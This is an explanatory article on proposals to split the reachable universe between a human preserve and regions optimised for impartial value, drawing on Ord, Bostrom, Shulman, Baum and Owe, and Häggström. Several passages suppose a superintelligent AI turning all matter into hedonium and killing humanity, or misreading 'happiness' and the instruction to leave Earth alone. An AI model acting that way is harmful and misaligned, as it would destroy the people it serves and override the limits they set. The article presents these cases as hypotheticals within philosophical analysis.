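# Dividing the cosmos between local human values and impartial value

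## What there is to divide, and between which values

Dividing the cosmos is a proposal in ethics and long-term strategy about how a spacefaring civilisation descended from humanity should use the matter and energy of space. Its supporters would keep a nearby region, the preserve, for life as present people want it, with families, towns, religions and ordinary work. They would use the rest of what spacecraft could reach, the outer region, to produce as much impartial value as possible, which might mean filling distant galaxies with minds very unlike ours. Some critics would reserve nothing for humans, while others would not devote distant space to optimisation at all. Much of the disagreement depends on how large the outer region is compared with the preserve, and on what people with different values would do with more space.

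### How much spacecraft could reach

The reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that spacecraft leaving Earth could still get to, has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The observable universe, from which light or other signals have had time to arrive since the Big Bang, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so the reachable part is about 4.5% of its volume. Multiplying the reachable volume by a recent estimate of galaxy density, Ord gets 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because nobody knows how many small, faint ones the surveys have missed. The reachable galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

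The limit comes from the expansion of space. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with its 54 nearest companions, but the distance to every galaxy outside this Local Group is growing. A spacecraft bound for one of those galaxies has to cross a gap that grows as it travels. On the standard model of cosmology, the expansion will become exponential, with lengths doubling every 12 billion years. Measured in today's distances, light that leaves now can cover c ∫ dt/a(t), where the integral runs from now to the infinite future and a(t) is the scale of space at time t relative to the present. When a(t) grows exponentially, the integral is finite, which gives the limit of 16.5 billion light years. Light sent now towards anything further away will never arrive.

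The boundary is also closing in, by about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. It would take some 150 billion years for only the Local Group to be left. A civilisation could therefore argue about the division for a very long time and lose almost none of the resources.

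The speed of spacecraft matters much more than how soon they leave. Spacecraft that average a tenth of the speed of light can get only a tenth as far as light can, so they can reach a thousandth of the volume, or roughly 20 million galaxies.

In the best-known version of the proposal, the preserve is the whole Milky Way, which is one galaxy in 20 billion, or 5 × 10^-11 of the total. A preserve the size of the solar system would contain one star out of at least 10^21.

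All this assumes that dark energy, the unexplained ingredient that makes the expansion accelerate, keeps a constant density. But in March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey run from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. Cosmologists disagree about how seriously to take them. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as very convinced by the result, and the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou as even more certain that the DESI team has misinterpreted it. *Supernovae Unite* (Tucker 2026) combines 2,884 exploding stars with other measurements and favours changing dark energy by 2.5 to 3.1 standard deviations, depending on the statistic, though a Bayesian comparison favours it only weakly.

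If dark energy is fading, the expansion might one day reverse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits one model of a fading field to the data and gets a 93.8% probability that it leads to eventual collapse. That figure depends heavily on the model and its starting assumptions. The best-fitting version of the same model does not collapse, and the fit gives no date for the reversal. The number of reachable galaxies stays finite as long as the expansion keeps accelerating, so Ord's boundary would still hold if dark energy weakened mildly. If the acceleration ended, the boundary would no longer hold and more galaxies would come within range. The Milky Way's share would then be even smaller, unless a collapse came first and destroyed the preserve along with everything else.

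### If other civilisations are expanding too

Ord's total is an upper limit that assumes we have no competitors. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate how much would be left for us if we do have some. Evolution on Earth seems to have passed through several very improbable "hard steps", and the chance of completing n such steps by time T rises as T to the power n. Since 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, most civilisations ought to appear much later than ours did. Hanson and colleagues propose that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe. A species like ours can arise only in space that nobody has yet taken, so it must appear before then, which would explain why we are early.

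Their model has three parameters. The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history, with six as the middle estimate. The rate at which expanding civilisations arise comes from treating humanity's date as a typical birth date for one. The speed of expansion comes from the fact that we see none of them. Slow expanders would be visible as huge altered regions of the sky, whereas fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so an empty sky suggests that they travel at more than half the speed of light. With these inputs, expanding civilisations already hold 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, or 0.0005% to 0.15% of Ord's 20 billion.

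Nobody has observed such a civilisation, and the estimate depends on the puzzle behind it, which goes away if there were very few hard steps and planets around long-lived stars are mostly barren. The model also assumes that expansion visibly changes a region of space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes this, arguing that machine industry could spread between the stars without being noticeable from afar. If so, the empty sky is weak evidence about speed, and expansion could be slower. Slower expansion would not give humanity a larger share, because in the model halving the speed halves the distance between civilisations, which leaves each with an eighth as many galaxies.

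Estimates also differ on the size of an average galaxy. Hanson and colleagues include many tiny galaxies, so their average galaxy has only about 10^8 stars against the Milky Way's 10^11, and they treat the Milky Way as worth about 1,000 average ones. Ord's star totals imply an average of at least 5 × 10^10 stars, which would make the Milky Way worth at most about two average galaxies. The choice hardly matters if the total is 20 billion galaxies, but it matters a good deal at the low end of the range that allows for aliens.

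| Assumption | Galaxies within reach | Milky Way's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, travel near the speed of light | 20 billion | 1 in 20 billion |
| Ord, travel at a tenth of that speed | 20 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Hanson and colleagues, upper end | 30 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Hanson and colleagues, lower end | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same, weighting galaxies by their stars | 100,000 | about 1 in 100 |

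In the last case, a preserve the size of the Milky Way would take about 1% of everything from the other side. That share is still small, but it is much larger than the negligible share on Ord's figures.

### Two distinctions between values

*If the stars were given out today*, a short web essay, divides 2 × 10^21 reachable stars in proportion to present wealth. Each dollar would entitle its owner to about 4.4 million stars. If only the Milky Way's stars were divided, it would take about 4,500 dollars of wealth to get one. It is hard to say what most people would do with 4.4 million stars, but on some moral views there is a good use for every one of them.

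Local human values are what present people want for themselves, their families, communities, places and traditions. A mother who wants her daughter to grow up healthy and take over the family farm has a local value, and another child doing the same on another farm would not satisfy it. Impartial value counts equally wherever, whenever and in whomever it occurs. Someone who gives to whichever malaria charity saves the most lives per pound, regardless of country, is acting on it.

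Values also differ in how much they gain from additional resources. Saturating values can be almost fully satisfied with a limited amount. *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of enjoying weekend parties, a wish that would be no better satisfied if the universe turned out to be ten times larger than expected. With linear values, twice the resources are always twice as good. A small-scale example is rescuing people from a sinking ferry, where saving forty is twice as good as saving twenty because the fortieth person matters as much as the first.

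Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses gambles to define what it means for one future to be "twice as good" as another. The best achievable future is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than the other future for certain. If value is linear in galaxies and extinction counts as zero, a perfectly used Milky Way is worth one 20-billionth of a perfectly used reachable universe. A gamble with a slightly better than 1 in 20 billion chance of that universe, and extinction otherwise, is then better than a guaranteed paradise in the Milky Way. Most people would find that gamble insane, which is some evidence against purely linear values. People who hold those values can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about 20 billion galaxies.

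*Stratified Utopia* argues that attachments to particular people and places tend to saturate, while impartial values tend to scale. The proposals to divide the cosmos rely on this pattern, but it does not hold by definition. A dynasty that wanted as many descendants as possible would have a local value with no ceiling. Average utilitarianism, on which the best outcome has the highest wellbeing per head, is impartial, yet by its standard a second galaxy would add nothing once everybody in the first was as well off as possible. Whether people's actual wishes saturate is an open and important question.

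### Total utilitarianism and hedonium

Total utilitarianism is the clearest example of a value that is both impartial and linear. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing across all beings. If n beings have wellbeing w each, the outcome is worth n × w, and adding a second galaxy with an identical population doubles that value. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, such a view sets no upper limit on value as long as there are enough happy people.

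A total utilitarian will therefore ask how much wellbeing any lump of matter could support, and human bodies support little for the resources they use. They need food, air, warmth and a planet to stand on, and most of the energy they use has no direct connection with how they feel. On Ord's figures, the Earth catches about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light and supports some 8 billion people with it. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* imagines surrounding a star with solar panels and using the power to run computers. This would allow about 10^42 operations per second, enough for at least 10^25 minds of human complexity, or about a million billion times the present population. Arbital describes the wider calculation as "extreme handwaving", and it assumes that a computation can have experiences. But even if the estimate were a billion times too high, the computers could still support about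 a million times the present population.

A total utilitarian would not have to stop at minds like ours either. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) describes an AI whose only final goal is pleasure. To get the most out of its resources, it might simulate little more than the brain's reward circuitry, leaving out memory, perception, language and the capacity to plan. It could simulate what is left in less detail, replace repeated computations with stored answers, and let many minds share most of their machinery. The result is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. According to the reference entry *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay. A related term, utilitronium, can cover matter optimised for whatever a utilitarian considers good, such as satisfied preferences.

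The wider term is useful because total utilitarianism recommends hedonium only when combined with hedonism, the theory that wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. A total utilitarian who thinks wellbeing also requires friendship or knowledge would want richer minds, though probably still not in human bodies, and would object just as much to leaving a galaxy unused.

Someone with local and saturating values can have nearly everything they want in a small region near Earth, and may dislike or not care about what happens beyond it. A total utilitarian would think that this region holds only a tiny part of the good that could exist, and that the people living there are using it inefficiently. This raises the question of who or what should govern the nearby region and the rest, and on what grounds.

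## The case for a human preserve in an optimised cosmos

### Sparing one galaxy

The idea of a Milky Way preserve comes from two pages of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a discussion of what goals people should give a superintelligent AI. One option is to have the AI work out what is objectively right, which humans have so far failed to do, and then act on it. Bostrom worries that if hedonistic utilitarianism, which judges actions by the balance of pleasure over suffering, is true, the AI might turn everything within reach into hedonium, and we would probably all die. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes the passage.

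Bostrom would rather keep "a small preserve, say the Milky Way" from being turned into hedonium. About a hundred billion other galaxies would still be converted. Humans and other animals in the preserve could live in civilisations that last for billions of years, and could eventually turn into "beatific posthuman spirits". A hundred billion is five times Ord's estimate of the number of galaxies within reach, but on either figure hedonistic utilitarians would give up a minute fraction of what they want to save everyone else from losing everything.

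Bostrom claims that someone who keeps the preserve can still give morality great weight, not that keeping it would be right. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, keeping it would be wrong, because turning the Milky Way into hedonium as well would produce more pleasure. Someone who keeps the preserve lacks only an "unconditional lexically dominant preference" for acting permissibly, one that overrides everything else however small the moral gain and however much must be sacrificed. Häggström objects that the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant, since the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way.

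Bostrom imagines a single decision-maker who knows which moral theory is true and chooses not to follow it completely. Later defences mostly drop the assumption that the true theory is known, and present the division as a compromise between views that might each be right.

### Why humans would need a reserved share

People would need a preserve only if others had a stronger claim to the resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that on most theories of wellbeing there could be beings with such a claim. They define a super-beneficiary as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea is familiar from Robert Nozick's 1974 utility monster, a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require everyone to give up everything for it. Nozick's monster was a thought experiment,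 but Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, could become super-beneficiaries in nine ways.

Several of the nine concern the resources needed to create and sustain minds. Anyone with spare hardware could copy a digital mind quickly, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. Each mind would also need little energy. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, if the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

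A digital mind could also run faster than ours. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human's would live through a thousand years in one calendar year. Extra speed needs extra hardware, and at first the resources required rise roughly in proportion to the speed, so running faster does not produce much more life per unit of energy. But it lets one individual keep benefiting from more resources long after a human would have run out of uses for them. The wellbeing of such a mind would therefore rise almost linearly with resources over a wide range, whereas human wellbeing tends to level off.

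Engineered minds could also enjoy life more than humans can. Boredom and tolerance soon wear away most human pleasures, because evolution favoured whatever led to reproduction, and happiness often did not. Designers could leave out boredom and tolerance, and they might also be able to produce pleasures more intense than any human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating matters as much. Selection would therefore have favoured making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, but an engineered mind could have pleasures as strong as those pains.

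Theories that equate wellbeing with getting what one wants have much the same implication, since a designer could create a mind whose only wish, that at least fourteen stars exist, is already satisfied. Few people would think this mind was doing well, and some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences. But a digital mind could want love, knowledge and achievement, as we do, and get them in virtual reality using few resources. Superhumanly strong preferences are harder to make sense of. Standard utility theory defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so any comparison between two agents needs a further rule. Some of these rules give every agent equal weight, which rules out this kind of super-beneficiary but might give a thermostat as much weight as a person.

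Other theories list several goods that make a life go well. On these theories, digital minds could do better than us by keeping up more and deeper friendships, pursuing more elaborate projects, or never doing anything wrong. The last of the nine routes is the size of the mind. If wellbeing grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, the most efficient minds are tiny, and if it grows faster, they are gigantic. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if the relationship changed at around our own size, which would be quite a coincidence.

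Having nine routes makes the conclusion more secure, since only one has to work. But all nine depend on digital minds having moral status, and adding routes does not make that more likely. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* also objects that a super-beneficiary is defined by how well an individual turns resources into its own wellbeing, whereas fast copying only produces more individuals. A total utilitarian can ignore this distinction, because the same total wellbeing counts equally whether it comes from more individuals or from higher wellbeing in each. The distinction matters to people who think that claims belong to individuals and that many small claims do not add up to one big one, because on their view a trillion ordinary digital minds would each have only an ordinary claim.

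Digital minds might push humans out even if they had only ordinary claims, such as claims to income and votes. Governments might pay everyone a basic income once machines do most of the work, with digital minds qualifying on the same terms. Because digital minds multiply so fast, the equal payment would then have to fall towards what one of them needs to survive, which is less than a human needs. If governments instead spent the money where it did the most good, they would buy a year of life for a digital mind before they bought a day for a human. And under one person, one vote, digital minds would soon control taxes and property law. So people who aren't utilitarians also have a reason to want a share for humans, and to want it agreed before such minds exist.

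### Splitting by percentage

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for sharing resources:

- Policy A: 100% to humans.
- Policy B: 100% to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From what Shulman and Bostrom call an ordinary human perspective, C may be more than 90% as good as A, because an economy of digital minds would be so productive that 0.01% of its wealth would exceed everything humanity has today by many orders of magnitude. The utilitarian figure is simple arithmetic and would hold even if the lives in the human share counted for nothing, whereas the human figure is a guess about what people want and is right only if most human wishes can be largely satisfied with a small share of the resources.

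The recommendation is to trade some chance of A and some chance of B for a better chance of C. Both sides might accept this unless one is already very likely to win. Suppose each would otherwise try to win outright, and would get nothing if it lost. On the scores above, humans do better with C unless their chance of winning is over 90%, and total utilitarians do better with C unless theirs is over 99.99%.

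Shulman and Bostrom offer four reasons for C: it hedges against moral error, reflects moral pluralism, makes game-theoretic sense, and may be the only politically realistic option. These reasons don't always apply together. If total utilitarians held all the power, they would have no game-theoretic or political reason to leave humans anything, but they would still have reason to hedge against the chance that their moral theory is mistaken.

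The techniques that could produce wellbeing so efficiently could also produce suffering just as efficiently. Shulman and Bostrom therefore want C to include measures against that, even if these leave humans somewhat worse off. Humans can thrive without anyone creating superhumanly bad lives, and preventing such lives matters greatly on many moral views, including total utilitarianism.

They admit that C is easy to describe, but that it would be hard to keep one side from harming the other once digital minds outnumber us. As a moral precedent for the human share, they mention the protection that societies already give to minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

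### Replacing or preserving what exists

Shulman and Bostrom ask how to share resources with new kinds of beings, while Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, ask whether anything should take our place. Baum and Owe, who work at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, also use the title, shortened to ECB, as the name of their proposal. ECB would preserve Earth and some of its surroundings for humans and other life on Earth, and "radically optimize" the rest of the accessible cosmos for some conception of moral value. Baum published a version as sole author in the journal *Futures* in April 2026, and calls it "a rough proposal" on Baum's *Publications* page.

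The argument starts with a cosmic genie that will grant humanity a single wish. The genie can do anything physics allows, such as sending spacecraft to distant planets or taking planets apart to build swarms of solar collectors, and it will carry on for as long as physics allows. But it cannot do moral reasoning, so people can tell it to maximise expected utility but not to do whatever is good. Unlike Bostrom's superintelligence, which was meant to find out what is right, the genie leaves that job to us, so any mistake in our moral views would spread as far as its spacecraft could travel.

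If people wished for as much wellbeing as possible, the genie might well replace them. This raises what Baum and Owe call the Difficult Question: should we replace humans with something superior in every morally relevant respect if every human would die as a result? One intuition is that we should make things better if we can, and that being human gives nobody extra moral weight. Another is that human extinction would be an immense loss, and that it is too much to expect people to bring about their own deaths and those of their families and friends. Many moral theories do not require us to optimise anything, and there may also be value in keeping good things roughly as they are. Baum and Owe set aside cases in which humans merge with machines or upload their minds, where it is unclear whether anything has replaced us. They also ask the question about all life on Earth, and that version would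 be just as hard for someone who loved forests but cared nothing for humans.

The Difficult Question assumes that something new could be superior to what already exists in every morally relevant respect. If it matters morally that something is already here, with a history and people attached to it, then nothing new could be superior in every such respect, and the situation could never arise. Otherwise, the case for refusing has to rest on how much we can be morally required to do.

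Baum and Owe would avoid the choice between replacement and preservation by giving each view its own territory. Earth is such a small part of the cosmos that people who favour replacement would give up almost nothing by sparing it, or even the whole Milky Way. People who favour preservation would give up the chance to spread beyond the boundary, and perhaps some astronomy. Baum and Owe think this loss is small too, because Earth life has so far only sent five probes on their way out of the solar system. That is weak evidence of what people would want to do with better technology, since nobody has yet been able to do much more.

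They also suggest that the division might be the best possible arrangement rather than a compromise. Preserving a place and optimising it each have finite value, and nobody can do both, so the best plan is to preserve a place wherever preservation is worth more. Earth may be the only such place, because it has a living biosphere. This argument supports a much smaller preserve than the argument from compromise does. On Arbital's rough estimate, preserving the solar system would have to be worth more than the 10^25 minds that the Sun's output could run. Preserving the Milky Way, with some 10^11 stars, would have to be worth more than 10^36 minds, although nearly all of it is lifeless as far as anyone knows. People who believe that preservation is best only where there is life should want to preserve the solar system and allow the rest of the galaxy to be optimised.

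Baum and Owe's political argument is that guaranteeing Earth for humans could help avoid war. Some people might fight to stop a technology that could replace them, and rival groups might fight over who gets to use it first. The guarantee could ease both conflicts. Baum and Owe cite a count of about 13,400 nuclear weapons in the world at the time, and a war that ended civilisation would leave nobody to do anything with the cosmos. But the guarantee settles only whether humans survive. Groups that agreed on that could still go to war over what to do with the other 20 billion galaxies, and Baum and Owe accept that such disagreement could remain.

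Finally, the preserve works as insurance. An AI told to maximise happiness might misread the instruction and fill the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, but Earth would still be there. Baum and Owe note that this fails if the boundary also fails. The two failures would probably go together, since an AI that misreads "happiness" could just as easily misread "leave Earth alone". The preserve is better insurance against a mistake in our values, where the AI does exactly what we asked but we asked for the wrong thing.

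An alternative to a preserve is for humans and optimised beings to live side by side. The optimised beings could help us with our problems, and they might enjoy having us around as pets or historical specimens. Baum and Owe doubt that there is much value in preserving Earth life without preserving Earth, and suggest that anyone who would like us as pets would like Earth even more as a wildlife park. They leave the problem of infinite value unsolved. If there is any chance that the future contains infinite value, a theory that simply adds up value cannot rank the division above or below its alternatives, because infinity plus any amount is still infinity. This problem affects every argument that adds up value across the cosmos, so it is not a reason to reject a preserve in particular.

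They doubt that the whole cosmos should stay in its natural state, but they say they cannot definitively reject the case for optimising Earth too. They also leave open whether it would be wise to postpone the decision until humanity has thought about it for longer.

### Slices, shells and deadlines

Baum and Owe do not say where the boundary should be, what the outer region is for, or how people should live on Earth. The outer region need not contain hedonium. In separate work, Owe has argued for filling the universe with new ecosystems, which would start from Earth's and evolve in their own directions. GCRI's *Greening the Universe* describes the result as "weird and beautiful Earths". If people cannot agree on a single aim, they could cut the outer region into slices like a pie, with Earth at the centre, and optimise each slice for a different aim. The slices could be unequal in size.

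Another variant deals with the possibility that methods of optimisation improve as optimisation spreads outwards from close to home. Somebody would then have to decide whether to redo the inner zone, which might mean replacing the beings who lived there. This is the Difficult Question again, with optimised beings in the position of humans, and Baum and Owe suggest the same answer, which is to leave the old zone alone and use the new methods further out. Repeated many times, this would produce a series of concentric zones. Little value would be lost if most of the improvements came early, while the optimised zone was still small. This answer also follows from the case for a human preserve, because if humans should be spared on the grounds that they already exist, the same reason will apply to the optimised beings when something better becomes possible.

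Baum and Owe would also leave holes in the outer region around any other inhabited planets and around places that are valuable for other reasons, a pattern they call Indigenous Cosmic Cheese. They compare alien populations to the indigenous peoples whom settlers on Earth treated so badly. They also consider giving the outer region over to an alien civilisation's values if those turned out to be better than ours, because they think favouring values for coming from Earth would be mere bias. If Hanson and colleagues are right that we would meet other expanding civilisations within about 2 billion years, a plan for the outer region would need some provision for them.

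*Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, replaces the single boundary with a series of shells around Earth. In the innermost shell, life goes on much as it does now, with ordinary jobs and weekend parties, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. Going outwards, institutions improve, people live for centuries, everyone has material abundance, and bodies become customisable and then partly mechanical. Later shells contain people with recognisably human psychology in simulated worlds, followed by minds that are not human in any meaningful sense. The shells just inside the outermost one contain beings in states of optimised welfare, perhaps vast numbers of small euphoric minds or perhaps a single enormous one. The outermost shell, which the essay calls "sludge", may contain nobody, only whatever arrangement of matter best fits our idealised values.

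The order makes sense if people who want strange things do not mind being far away. When a reader asked whether anyone who wanted to live forever or have a mechanical body would have to leave Earth, the author said this was plausible, unless people with traditional tastes turned out not to mind immortal robots as neighbours. But someone with a mechanical body might still want to live in their home town. A total utilitarian will also regard most of the cosmos as wasted if the outermost shells contain no one who can feel anything, because volume grows with the cube of distance and the outer half of the radius holds seven-eighths of the space.

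The essay's moral case rests partly on a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle", which says that when we imagine the best future, nobody should find themselves mourning a loss. Turning Earth into hedonium would give a great many people something to mourn, whereas few would miss a distant galaxy they had never thought about. As a strict rule, the principle is impossible to satisfy. The essay itself gives an example it can't handle. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple never rose on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were demolished to make room for it. More space elsewhere would not help, because both groups want the same hill. A total utilitarian would also mourn the unused Milky Way. The principle is more plausible as a reason to keep losses few and small, which dividing the cosmos by place does quite well.

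*Stratified Utopia* argues against dividing the cosmos by era, for example by giving everything to local human values for the first million years and everything to impartial value after that. Many people want their descendants to flourish indefinitely, even if they do not care how many there are. Under a division by era, everyone alive at the deadline would be turned into raw material, along with every sacred site, and someone would have to tell the inhabitants that their time was over. The paper adds that human governments have long experience with borders in space but none with borders in time. Hong Kong is a partial exception, since Britain gave it up when a 99-year lease on most of its territory expired, but that handover did not require the inhabitants to die.

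The size of the universe strengthens the case for dividing by place rather than by era. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so no spacecraft could reach it in the first million years. If spacecraft left for the outer region at the start, the impartial side would gain only the Milky Way and its small satellites at the deadline. The people living there would lose everything so that the impartial side could gain about one part in 20 billion. If nobody left until the deadline, the impartial side would do much worse, because on Ord's figures it would lose about 4 million galaxies to the delay, compared with one to a Milky Way preserve. A defender of eras could reply that a million years is some 40,000 generations, much further ahead than most people's attachments extend, but the people alive at the deadline would have attachments too.

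### How large the preserve would be

| Proposal | Preserve | Outer region | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The Milky Way | Hedonium | Sparing one galaxy costs a tiny fraction of the good |
| Shulman and Bostrom, policy C | 0.01% of resources, in no particular place | Super-beneficiaries | Moral error, pluralism, game theory, political realism |
| Baum and Owe | Earth and its vicinity, possibly up to the Milky Way | Any moral value, or several | Compromise between preservation and replacement |
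| *Stratified Utopia* | Inner shells, perhaps as far as the local galaxy cluster | Ever stranger minds, then perhaps none | People with different values want different resources |

Policy C would give humans 0.01% of 20 billion galaxies, which is 2 million galaxies, or one for every 4,000 people now alive. Bostrom's preserve is a single galaxy, though that sounds much more generous than 0.01%. A preserve of Earth alone would be vastly smaller still. *Stratified Utopia* at one point imagines a split of 99% to 1%, which would give local human values 200 million galaxies, far more than the inner shells it describes. The percentages in these proposals illustrate how little each side would have to give up, and nobody has worked them out from what people need.

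If there are other civilisations, the comparison can reverse. At the low end of the estimate by Hanson and colleagues, with 100,000 mostly tiny galaxies, policy C would leave humans only about a billion stars, or roughly 1% of the Milky Way. An agreement that promises humans a percentage therefore gives them more than one that promises a place if the universe is empty, but less if it is crowded. People whose wishes saturate should prefer the place, because they would have little use for 2 million galaxies but could suffer badly from getting too little.

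A preserve for people who want to go on living as they do now probably needs more than one planet, because planets do not stay habitable forever. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, expects Earth's present habitability to end in a billion years if nobody intervenes, and describes enormous engineering projects to protect it against seven threats, including a brightening Sun and the loss of water. A preserve limited to Earth or the solar system would eventually depend on projects like these, which are far from life as people now know it. Adding a few thousand nearby stars would give the inhabitants somewhere else to go, while taking almost nothing from the share devoted to impartial value. The whole Milky Way is far more than anyone would need for this purpose, and the reason to offer it is that the impartial side would still give up very little.

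### How likely such a division is

Only *Stratified Utopia* puts a probability on the outcome. It gives four premises which together would lead to a division by distance, with a figure for each:

- Resources go to whoever values them most (75%).
- Local and impartial values have comparable influence when the division takes place (50%).
- At that time, people with local values still want nearby resources and people with impartial values still want distant ones (45%).
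- The division lasts (30%).

The author expects resources to go to whoever values them most under several mechanisms, including markets, bargaining and even war, where each side would fight hardest for what it cares about most. One reader replied that a war would probably end with the winner taking everything. In support of comparable influence, the author points out that people with impartial values are over-represented among those with wealth, political power or a say in how companies train AI. But one faction might come to dominate, or people might build an AI with goals that nobody shares. The low figure for an agreement lasting reflects doubts about whether anyone could enforce it over cosmic timescales, and whether attack might be easier than defence.

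Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30 ≈ 0.05, or 5%. The author calls this a naive multiplication and, in reply to comments, widens the estimate to "maybe 5-10%". The calculation is correct if each figure is the probability of that premise given that the earlier ones hold, but the author does not say whether this is the case. If the figures are separate estimates, the probability that all four premises hold could be anywhere from zero to 30%, depending on how much they overlap. The same reader complained that the essay starts with an attractive future and then looks for ways to get there, and the author agreed that the criticism was fair.

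The four premises would be enough to produce a division, but not all of them are necessary. A division could happen even if one kind of value had far more influence than the other. For example, total utilitarians who controlled everything might still leave the Milky Way to everyone else, because they would be giving up one galaxy in 20 billion and could not be certain that they were right.

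## The case for reserving nothing

The case for a preserve relies heavily on the preserve being small. Total utilitarians would lose only one galaxy in 20 billion, so refusing looks petty. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks this measures the loss in the wrong way. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, he pictures Bostrom writing the last piece of code for a superintelligent AI and choosing whether it will turn everything within reach into hedonium, or everything except the Milky Way. Since the other galaxies become hedonium either way, Häggström argues that we should judge the decision by what happens in the Milky Way. As an illustration, the preserve might hold 10^24 thriving beings where hedonium would have allowed 10^45 even happier ones for about as long. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve would then be many orders of magnitude worse than any other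 immoral act on Earth. Häggström cannot see how that choice is compatible with "placing great weight on morality", as Bostrom claims.

### Two ways to measure the loss

One can measure an outcome as a fraction of the best possible outcome or by how far it falls short in absolute terms. Suppose that a galaxy of hedonium holds 10^45 beings and that each being counts equally. Converting all 20 billion galaxies gives 2 × 10^55 beings. Sparing the Milky Way as a preserve for 10^24 beings lowers that total by about 10^45. As a fraction, this division achieves 99.999999995% of the best outcome. In absolute terms, it forgoes about 10^35 times the present human population, or 10^21 beings for every one who lives in the preserve.

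Häggström made up these numbers to illustrate the point, and they favor hedonium. Arbital's rough estimate implies a billionth as many minds, but that would still be a trillion minds for every inhabitant of the preserve.

The fraction is a poor measure of the loss because it depends on things the decision does not affect. If other civilisations left us only 100,000 galaxies, the fraction lost by sparing the Milky Way would be 200,000 times larger, although the same beings would be missing. If astronomers found that the reachable universe was ten times larger than they thought, the fraction would be ten times smaller, but nobody in the Milky Way would be better off. Häggström compares the fractional argument to excusing a murder on the grounds that more than 7 billion other people are still alive. One murder today removes about one person in 8 billion, which is a larger fraction of humanity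 than the Milky Way is of the reachable galaxies.

Bostrom (2011) makes much the same point in *Infinite Ethics*. He supposes that 100,000 other planets have each had their own holocaust. The one on Earth would then be a tiny part of all the suffering in the universe, but it would still have destroyed millions of lives. He argues that we should judge our acts by the difference they make "in absolute terms".

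This does not flatly contradict the proposal for a preserve. In the passage, Bostrom explains how theories that add up value can cope with a very large universe, without endorsing those theories. Converting everything also scores highest whether outcomes are compared by absolute differences or by fractions. Bostrom already grants that keeping the preserve would be wrong if hedonistic utilitarianism were true, so the conflict is over how wrong it would be. Someone who measures other wrongs by absolute differences cannot measure this one by fractions to make it seem small.

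The fraction tells us something about the person choosing. A woman with 10 billion dollars who gives away all but one million could still save many lives with that million, but most people would say she gives morality great weight, because they look at everything she has done with her money. Häggström looks only at the last million. That seems right if the question is whether she should keep it, and the question about the Milky Way is also whether to keep it.

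If the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks is probable, the problem of infinite value returns, and converting the Milky Way would appear to make no difference. But Bostrom describes a repair, adapted from the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, that avoids comparing the totals. One world is better than another if we can enlarge any finite set of places until that world has more value within the set, and still has more however many places we then add. Häggström's two options are identical outside the Milky Way, so once the set includes the whole galaxy, full conversion is ahead by the same amount however far we enlarge it. The objection therefore still holds.

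### Replacement without killing anyone

In Häggström's example, the AI kills everybody on Earth, which makes the strict impartial position easy to dislike. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion without any killing. Shiller starts from a principle most people accept, that we should not benefit ourselves a little by doing far greater harm to future generations. We believe this about climate change, even though our policies also affect which people will be born. He argues that we should then also accept the reverse, that we ought to make future generations much better off when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us.

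It is hard to accept a duty not to lower people's wellbeing without also accepting a duty to raise it. When our choice determines who will exist, we don't raise or lower any particular person's wellbeing. A ban on lowering wellbeing can then only mean a ban on choosing the worse-off population, which amounts to a requirement to choose the better-off one.

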